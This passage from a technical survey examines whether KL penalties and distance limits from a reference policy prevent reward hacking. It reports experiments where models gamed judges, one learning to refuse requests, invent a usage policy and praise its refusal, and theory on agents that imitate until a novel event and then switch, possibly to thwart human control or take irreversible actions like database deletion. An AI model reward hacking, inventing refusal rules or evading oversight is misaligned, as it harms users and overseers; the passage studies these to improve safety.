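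The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. From a starting point inside it, steepest ascent moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along the face. True reward rises along the first stretch if $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, but it may fall after the path bends. Suppose the path now makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum rate per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the path, and true reward falls if this is more than 90 degrees. Training can safely continue while

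$$\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$$

(The paper's pseudocode states this condition backwards.) For example, if $\varphi$ is 70 degrees, the proxy rises at 34% of its maximum rate. If $\theta$ could be as large as 30 degrees, the threshold is 50% and training should stop. If $\theta$ is at most 15 degrees, the threshold is 26% and training can continue. The proxy's rate of increase never rises along a path of steepest ascent, so stopping at the threshold gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

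Designers have to know an upper limit on $\theta$. If their limit is too low, true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. They also need the occupancy measures, which they can compute for small tasks but would have to estimate from noisy sample runs for large ones.

It is hard to bound the angle by checking ordinary behaviour, because the angle also depends on states that the reference policy almost never visits. Suppose a task has a million state-action pairs worth 1 or −1, which the proxy scores correctly, and one disaster worth −100,000, which the proxy scores as 0. The angle is then about 89.4 degrees, before any adjustment for directions in which policies cannot differ, and the rule would stop training at almost any bend in the path.

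Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, trees and random tasks with up to 512 states. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward, so they could calculate the angle exactly. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small. Reward is lost because the rule stops optimization as soon as any reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if most would keep rising.

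The safe stopping point in this theory depends on how fast the proxy is still rising, so it is not at a fixed distance. A KL budget doesn't adjust for that rate.

### Abrupt drops in older experiments

A stopping point that works for one agent may not work for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. For five of the proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at some size.

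In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. An observer who had seen only the smaller networks' results would have had no reason to expect this.

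Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training steps in the Atari game. True reward rose at first and then declined, but they did not call this decline abrupt. All four abrupt drops came from agents trained with PPO, which limits how much each update changes the policy, so limits on single updates did not prevent them. But these agents had no trusted reference policy to stay close to, so the drops are not evidence against limiting total distance from one.

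### Tests of KL penalties in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested whether a penalty would stop a chat model from exploiting a language model that graded its answers. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then trained chat models to score well with them. When these smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the training score usually climbed to nearly 9 while the gold score eventually fell. Using a larger trained judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

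The team then used the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight. A large enough penalty would have to stop it, because the policy would hardly move. None of the four nonzero penalties was that large, so the sweep is evidence about practical settings, not about distance limits in general.

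When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, but the answers were worse than the scores implied. The Llama model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them and praise its own refusal, and the gold judge gave these answers high scores. The model also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Its gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A short trial would have given little warning of this change, and judging by the gold score, it would have looked like an improvement.

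*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar result for models that search for loopholes in systems of rules. A KL penalty changed their behaviour only slightly, and they kept finding loopholes as long as some reward was available.

Ackermann and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The table shows accuracy on test problems with this judge and with a program that checked answers exactly. *Gradient regularization* is their alternative to a KL penalty.

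| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model's accuracy collapsed when it was trained against the judge, and adding the penalty prevented this. When the models were trained against the program, which is much harder to fool, the penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger one's.

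Differences in how the two teams scaled rewards may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues divided the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, as is usual in GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this step. If the standard deviation is about 0.1, dividing by it makes the reward ten times as large relative to the penalty, so a penalty weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.01 with raw scores. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the reward as the answers converge on the same high score.

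### A penalty can preserve the reference policy's errors

If a proxy gives the same reward to honest and hacked answers, the optimal KL-penalized policy has the same mix of the two as the reference policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compared this prediction with ordinary training in a model small enough to calculate every probability exactly.

The model had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 multiplication problems. The program that checked its answers also accepted one planted wrong answer per problem. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong on average. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training without a KL penalty cut this share to 2.5%. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the program rejected a wrong answer on some problems, training made that answer less likely on all of them. Raising the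 penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.3 brought the share back to its original level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, so that none counteracted it, training with GRPO raised the share of wrong answers by 66 percentage points. A KL penalty would help in that case, because the reference policy's mix of answers is better than the one training would reach. Li and colleagues planted the errors in a very small model, so the effects may differ in size in large ones. But the experiment shows that staying close to the reference policy can prevent training from correcting that policy's faults.

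### Alternatives to limiting distance

Gradient regularization, which did best in every column of the table, does not limit distance. It penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which describes the direction and rate at which the objective changes with the model's weights. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the proxy reward. The reasoning is that true reward usually changes smoothly between similar answers, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. To estimate the penalty, the training code moves the weights slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two gradients.

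On general instructions, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a model trained with a KL penalty and 44.2% for one trained with neither. The theory assumes continuous actions, which text does not have. The method does not protect against a broad, flat region where the proxy is wrong, and it does not bound the probability of a rare disaster.

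Another approach keeps the KL-penalized objective and repairs the proxy first. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers experts should label for this purpose. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the repaired proxy and $\nu$ the distribution of labelled answers. Compared with optimizing $h$ directly, optimizing $r$ loses at most

$$\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\nu(h - r)$$

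on the penalized objective. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy optimized for $r$, the policy optimized for $h$, or any policy on the path between them makes an answer more likely than $\nu$ does. If experts label only the reference policy's answers, $C$ can be enormous.

Their method, *envelope sampling*, makes $C$ as small as possible for a range of plausible true rewards. It draws answers from a policy trained on the faulty proxy and keeps the less likely ones more often. In one test, a model wrote clinical notes and a judge rewarded completeness, including vital signs that the model had invented. Another language model stood in for the expert and labelled eight notes, and the team used these labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from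 the original model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimization raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 labels from envelope sampling it was 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues did not compare their method with stronger penalties, and their theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score, which developers usually can't verify. In terms of the five premises, the method extends the validated distribution to the region that training will reach, so the policy doesn't have to stay where the proxy was first checked.

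### Current training practice

Recent recipes differ on whether to use a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the technical reports for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without one, while the Kimi K2 report describes training with one. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments because it did not improve results. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two more projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without a penalty. The researchers on one of them argued that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it supports better reasoning. The Wasserstein paper also calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do without correcting the proxy.

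Developers have mostly dropped the penalty where a program checks the answers. The mathematics results above suggest that they did so because the penalty slows learning there and the reward is harder to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving it out is riskier with reward models and language-model judges. GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 and Kimi K2 are all open-weight models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how companies train the strongest models of late 2026.

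When a model is trained without a penalty or a cap, no explicit control supports the third premise. Developers can still measure how far the finished model has moved from the original reference policy and apply the earlier bounds to that distance. The distance can be large even when the average change per token is small. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 2,000-token answer, which is too far for the KL bound to limit the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster.

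## When the reference policy only imitates trusted behaviour

The second premise is that the reference policy behaves like the validated distribution. This is easy to take for granted because people often don't distinguish between the behaviour they trust, the model trained to imitate it, and the data on which they checked the proxy. A distance limit keeps the optimized policy close only to the imitating model.

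The data can differ from what the policy later meets, even if the policy never moves. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare the reward model's training data, $D_{\text{train}}$, with the prompts and answers that occur in use, $D_\pi$. As in the earlier bound for best-of-n, a proxy with a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the training data has an average error in use of at most

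$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}$$

The square root is at most one factor for the change in prompts times another for the change in answers. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are medical, but half of users' prompts are. The factor for prompts is then $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.01 + 0.5^2/0.99}$, or about 5, so an error of 0.01 could become 0.05 even if the policy is identical to the reference. A KL penalty compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure this change.

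### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The imitator can also differ from the person it imitates. Staying close to the imitator then doesn't guarantee staying close to the person, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a trusted coin that never lands heads, an imitating coin that lands heads with some small probability, say 0.5%, and an optimized coin identical to the imitating one. The trusted coin is only 0.005 nats from the imitating coin, but the optimized coin is infinitely far from the trusted coin.

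Let $\tau$ be the trusted policy. Training a model to imitate $\tau$ makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small. With the arguments in that order, the divergence hardly penalizes the model for giving some probability to something $\tau$ never does. The penalty in reinforcement learning then keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small. Designers want $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ to be small, but neither step controls it. With a budget of 1 nat, the optimized coin could land heads 30% of the time.

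A stricter measure, the maximum probability ratio, doesn't fix this. Maximum ratios can be chained, since a factor of 10 followed by another factor of 10 is at most a factor of 100. But the ratio between the imitator and the person is infinite if the imitator ever does something the person never does. A quantilizer built on an imitator therefore limits harm only relative to the harm the imitator would do, which may be more than the person would do.

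### What an imitator cannot rule out

An imitator can learn to give unwanted actions very little probability in familiar situations. If a person has faced the same choice a million times and never taken a certain action, a simple predictor might give that action a probability of about one in a million. Past behaviour is a much weaker guide in a situation that has never come up, so a careful imitator has to leave more possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument.

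The imitator is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of prediction by Bayes' rule. It combines all computable predictors into a single predictor, $\xi$. A predictor whose program is $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, and weight then shifts towards those that predict well. The agent's life is a single long history of actions and observations, in which trusted people chose the first $k$ actions. The proxy $U$ gives the whole history a score between 0 and 1. An event $E$ is anything that can become true of a history, and $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $x$.

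Suppose $E$ happens for the first time, after a history $h$. Take any score $v$ below the best expected score available from that point. Then some policy $\pi$ scores more than $v$ while staying within

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

for the whole rest of its life, whatever it observes. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ covers a number that tells the search when it has found a good enough policy. (The paper prints the bound with a division by $\ln 2$, which is looser but also true.)

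The proof gives every predictor in the mixture a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and from then on it predicts the actions of the high-scoring policy. This takes at most $\Delta$ extra bits of program, so the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Before $E$, the two predict exactly the same things, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. When $E$ happens, the twins together still hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of all the weight, and so for every later sequence of actions $a$

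$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(a)$$

The log-ratio is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$. This bound holds for every sequence, so the policy's maximum ratio is at most $2^\Delta$, and a cap on the ratio can exclude the policy only if the cap is below $2^\Delta$.

The agent's divergence from the imitator does not grow with the number of actions it takes afterwards. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits (an invented figure), the divergence would be at most 693 nats. That would be enormous for one chat reply, but a policy that averages 0.01 nats per token reaches it in about 69,000 tokens. The agent can also copy the imitator exactly until a simple, unprecedented event occurs, and only then switch.

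### Why more data helps slowly

The number of trusted actions, $k$, does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because simple events are no longer new once they have happened, and the new events that remain take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including $\log\log\log t$.

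The proof needs only the passage of time to supply unprecedented events, because reaching step $T$ is always unprecedented and some huge values of $T$, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions. But this doesn't limit how long the agent has to wait, and the next very simple event could come long after any real system has been switched off. The practical worry is about more ordinary novelty. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

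The theorem's other assumptions are also strong. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network might give simple new behaviour much less probability than $\xi$ does. The proxy must have a short program, though it does if the agent just adds up its rewards. The theorem proves only that a high-scoring policy exists, so the agent must be capable enough to find it. A near-maximal score must also be a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues find it fairly plausible that the only way to get such a score permanently is to thwart human control and set the reward directly.

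When a situation is too new for the imitator to predict what the person would do, the agent may still be able to predict what earns reward. Some situations will be too new for both, but goals often carry over to new situations better than habits do. After a strange opening in chess, for example, it is still clear what counts as winning, even if nobody can guess which move a particular player would make.

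### The experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary language model leaves openings of this kind. Their reference policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which is trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

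A fixed penalty per token worked badly because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The team instead built a hard cap into the network, which set how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. They trained three agents with a cap of 20 nats per episode and four with a cap of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

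The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a transcript of blank turns collects many rewards in few tokens. The agents even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. They used much of their budget in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more of the budget. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for the whole strategy, but they used almost all of it on the attempt and partly succeeded.

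The team then doubled the episode length without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10 nats. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues think the agents were further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a guess, because nobody can compute the probabilities of the process that produced Mixtral's training data.

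The experiment supports only part of the theory. The proof relies on a behaviour being simple because it scores well. Silence was simple and scored well, but the researchers acknowledge that its score wasn't what made it simple. They also did not test an unprecedented event. A budget of 20 nats is loose, enough to make certain something that the reference policy does once in 485 million tries, so behaviour could have changed a lot even without any special weakness in the imitator. The more informative finding is that one early switch was enough to cause a lasting change.

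### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives an action no more probability than the evidence firmly supports. It keeps each predictor whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all predictors ranked as high or higher. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept predictors assigns to it. Suppose two predictors remain. One gives three actions probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and the other gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The imitator uses 80%, 10% and 0%, and with the remaining 10% probability it asks a person what to do.

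If the set includes a correct model of the trusted person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than that person would. Call it $\nu_\alpha$. Lowering the reference probabilities can only raise the divergence, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

and any policy within a budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person. If the person would never do something, a policy at a finite distance from this imitator never does it either. The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the model's starting weight.

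Meeting that condition can make the agent ask for help many times. With the weights used in the theorem, a person whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits requires an $\alpha$ below $2^{-1000}$, and a set that inclusive will contain many predictors that disagree. Where they disagree completely, every action gets probability zero and the agent can only ask. In earlier work, Cohen and others proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare. But the probability could, for example, fall as slowly as $t^{-0.34}$, in which case it would still be 0.9% at the millionth step, after about 14,000 requests.

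Nobody knows how to build a practical version, so no experiments have tested the proposal. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the method to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

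### References that are too confident

An imitator can also rule out too much. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policies were neural networks trained on expert demonstrations. For each state, the network gave a normal distribution over actions. In states far from the demonstrations, where the variance should have been large, it collapsed to nearly zero.

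Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $m$ apart have a KL divergence of $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the means are 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 nats at $\sigma = 0.1$ but 50 nats at $\sigma = 0.01$. The penalty then pulls the policy hard towards the network's guess in exactly the states where that guess is worst. When Rudner and colleagues kept a reference policy's average actions fixed and reduced only its variance, the penalties and gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or stalled.

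They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, they gave every reference policy the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents trained with variances from neural networks reached at most 20% success and then got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100%. Neither using ensembles of networks nor setting a minimum variance solved the problem.

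In these tasks the reward was success at the task itself, so a looser penalty in unfamiliar states did no harm. With a flawed proxy, a looser penalty would let the optimizer move further from the reference policy in exactly the states where nobody has checked the proxy. Both groups want a reference policy that represents its own uncertainty, but Rudner and colleagues use that uncertainty to let the agent explore, while Cohen and colleagues use it to make the agent stop and ask for help.

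### Checking the proxy again as the policy moves

Developers can also keep the reference policy unchanged and extend the data. In iterated RLHF, they collect new human judgements on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again, so the validated distribution moves with the policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of this in simulation. A 7-billion-parameter gold model judged pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions per round, and the policy had 410 million parameters. After one round, gold reward turned negative at distances beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, gold reward stayed positive even at large distances when each round restarted from the original policy, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

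Pooling the judgements from every round worked best. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, because overoptimized policies were hard to repair. When each round continued from the last policy instead, average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the new labels.

The main obstacle is the cost of human labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) calls repeated collection "often intractable for human annotators". In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to avoid collecting new labels by giving old comparisons more weight when the policy had become more likely to produce those answers. They also moved the KL reference along with the policy. In one set of runs, the two changes together raised the win rate against reference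 summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%, but moving the reference alone raised it to 67.5%. The reweighting was also very mild, since a pair of answers that had become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more. Reweighting can't supply judgements about kinds of answers that nobody labelled.

New labels may be much more useful than old ones if developers choose them well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons, and requested comparisons for the pairs of answers on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained the usual way on 200,000. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. A larger reward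 model supplied all the feedback and judged the results, so the tenfold reduction in comparisons may not hold with human raters.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, each trained with fresh human preferences and user data. In week-long trials with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement. The eighth did not, although the team had evaluated candidates before release, partly by their win rates according to the reward models. Fresh data and retrained reward models therefore did not guarantee that each new model would do better with real users, but a trial could reveal a disappointing one within a week. That is soon enough if the chatbot is merely dull, but far too late if it causes a disaster. The trials also did not check whether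 the models were good for users, for which engagement is only a proxy.

Users can also change the training data unintentionally. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that when people share the outputs they like and developers train the next model on them, the users' choices act as a hidden reward that is difficult to control and could conflict with safety training. The next reference policy would then reflect choices that nobody had checked.

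New judgements also cover only situations that have already occurred. In the iterated simulation, each round's labels covered 2,000 answers, so a fault that appeared once in 10,000 answers would be missing from 82% of rounds. The policy in Cohen and colleagues' proof copies the imitator until something unprecedented happens, so no label collected before then would show anything wrong.

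## Small changes in action with large consequences

Suppose an agent has to get a woman out of a burning building, and its reward depends only on how soon she is outside. A strong enough optimizer might blow the building up. In online discussions, some people hope that current training methods make such plans unlikely, because they keep the probabilities of the agent's actions close to those of a known good policy. Others reply that the KL penalty used for this mostly affects sentences, so it stops a model from writing gibberish, but the model could still cheat at the end of several pages of fluent prose.

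The reply is a version of the main objection to the argument from distance, which is that a capable optimizer can do great damage through a small change in behaviour. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how developers add up the distance over a long task.

### The divergence of a whole run

Suppose an agent sees states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and takes actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the responses cancel in the ratio:

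$$\frac{P_\pi(\text{run})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{run})} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging under the new policy gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

$$K_{\text{run}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

An outcome such as an explosion either happens in a run or doesn't, so by the data processing inequality, the two-outcome calculation applies to whole runs, with $p$ as the share of the reference policy's runs that end in an explosion. If $p$ is one in a million, any policy that causes an explosion in half its runs diverges from the reference policy by at least 6.2 nats per run. This bound holds even if each sentence looks ordinary and the environment strongly amplifies a small action.

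The same rule applies to many small changes. Suppose an agent sets 1,000 doses of a drug, each with independent, normally distributed variation, and training raises every dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each change adds 0.005 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, for a total of 5 nats. The average combined dose rises by 3.16 of its own standard deviations, to a level that the reference policy exceeds about once in 1,300 runs. The divergence between the combined dose's distributions before and after training is also exactly 5 nats, so in this example the sum over steps equals the divergence in the outcome.

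A low enough limit on $K_{\text{run}}$ therefore restricts plans as well as sentences. A policy at a small distance from the reference policy can still do great damage if the distance is averaged over steps or situations, if a single act does enormous harm, or if the reference policy already takes the decisive act fairly often.

### Four conditions for great damage at a small distance

A low average divergence per step can hide a single harmful action. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions per run, and its developers report an average divergence of 0.001 nats per action. The agent could copy the reference policy at every step except one, where it always deletes the company's database. If the reference policy would do that once in 22,000 times at that step, the run's divergence is 10 nats, which matches the reported average. Discounting, which gives later steps less weight, can also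 hide a harmful action late in the run. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a divergence of 10 nats at the thousandth step adds only about 0.0004 nats to the discounted sum.

Two policies can be close on average even if they behave very differently in a rare situation. Suppose an agent comes across an administrator's password in one run out of 10,000. The reference policy misuses it once in a million such cases, and the optimized policy always does. The two policies are 13.8 nats apart in those runs but only 0.0014 nats apart on average. The bound on the overall rate of misuse still holds, since misuse occurs in only one run in 10,000. But an agent that completes a million runs a day would misuse a password about 100 times a day, and if a new customer's system exposes the password in every run, the agent will misuse it in every run. A situation that has never come up adds nothing to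 the average.

**Enormous harm from one act.** Under the reference policy, an agent that helps operate an electricity grid causes a national blackout once in a billion runs. Each blackout cancels the value of 10 million successful runs, so the average loss per run is a hundredth of the value of a successful run. Even if developers limit the whole run's divergence from the reference policy to 0.01 nats, the probability of a blackout can rise to about 0.08%, which raises the average loss to the value of about 8,000 successful runs.

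A policy can make a decisive act frequent with less divergence from the reference policy if the act is already fairly common. If the reference policy takes the act in 10% of its runs, raising that to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats, compared with 6.2 nats for an act that starts at one in a million.

### One irreversible act in a thousand steps

Long runs make the last of these conditions easier to meet, because an act that looks very rare at each step can be fairly common over a run. Suppose an agent works for 1,000 steps and could at any step make a large bank transfer that nobody can reverse. Under the reference policy, it does so with a probability of one in a million per step, or 0.1% per run. Training raises the probability to one in a thousand per step. The divergence at each step is

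$$0.001\,\ln 1{,}000 + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0069 - 0.0010 = 0.0059 \text{ nats.}$$

If the two policies behave identically after the transfer, only the steps up to and including it add to the divergence, and there are 632 of those on average. The total divergence is therefore about 3.7 nats, and the chance of a transfer within 1,000 steps rises from 0.1% to $1 - 0.999^{1{,}000}$, or 63%.

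The total is close to the minimum for this change, since raising the chance of the transfer from 0.1% to 63% requires at least 3.71 nats. But a developer would not find either number alarming, because 0.006 nats per step looks negligible, and 3.7 nats per run is less than the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for on passages of only 24 tokens. If the reference policy were a thousand times less likely to make the transfer, reaching 63% would require at least 8.1 nats, which is still less than the 10 nats they allowed for their other task.

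A limit of 0.1 nats on the whole run would keep the chance of a transfer below 4%, and a maximum ratio of $e$ on whole runs would keep it below 0.3%. Both limits are very strict for a long task. Over 1,000 steps, 0.1 nats is an average of 0.0001 nats per step, which leaves the agent little room to learn anything useful.

### Distance between visited states

A sum over actions also counts harmless changes. If an agent learns to read two files in a different order, it may end up in exactly the same position, but the change in its actions still uses up part of the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring distance between occupancy measures instead, the same frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the occupancy measure is

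$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}$$

To compare this distance with the one based on actions, imagine ending each run at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state and action. These are only part of the run, so by the data processing inequality

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

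Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two distances are equal when a model writes a single reply, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. In that case, the ordinary KL penalty is already a penalty on occupancy. The distances can differ when an agent uses tools or holds a conversation, because the environment can respond unpredictably and several routes can lead to the same state.

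### The correlated-proxy theorem

The same paper defines a good proxy as one that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A good proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong about states and actions that the reference policy never visits, which is where extremal Goodhart would be expected. Learned reward models can also be good proxies. If a model's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

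Let $\tilde g$ be the optimized policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and let $g$ be the corresponding gain in true reward. The theorem is

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\;\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

The proof starts by scaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus $r$ times the true reward then has variance $1-r^2$. The chi-squared inequality limits how far the average of this difference can move, and rearranging gives the theorem.

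Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9, and a policy gains 0.8 standard deviations on the proxy. If the policy's chi-squared divergence is 1, it must gain at least 0.40 standard deviations of true reward. If the divergence is 9, the lower bound is −0.56, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss. The proxy gain can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and the theorem rules out reward hacking only if the gain is at least 44% of this maximum at a correlation of 0.9, or 87% at a correlation of 0.5.

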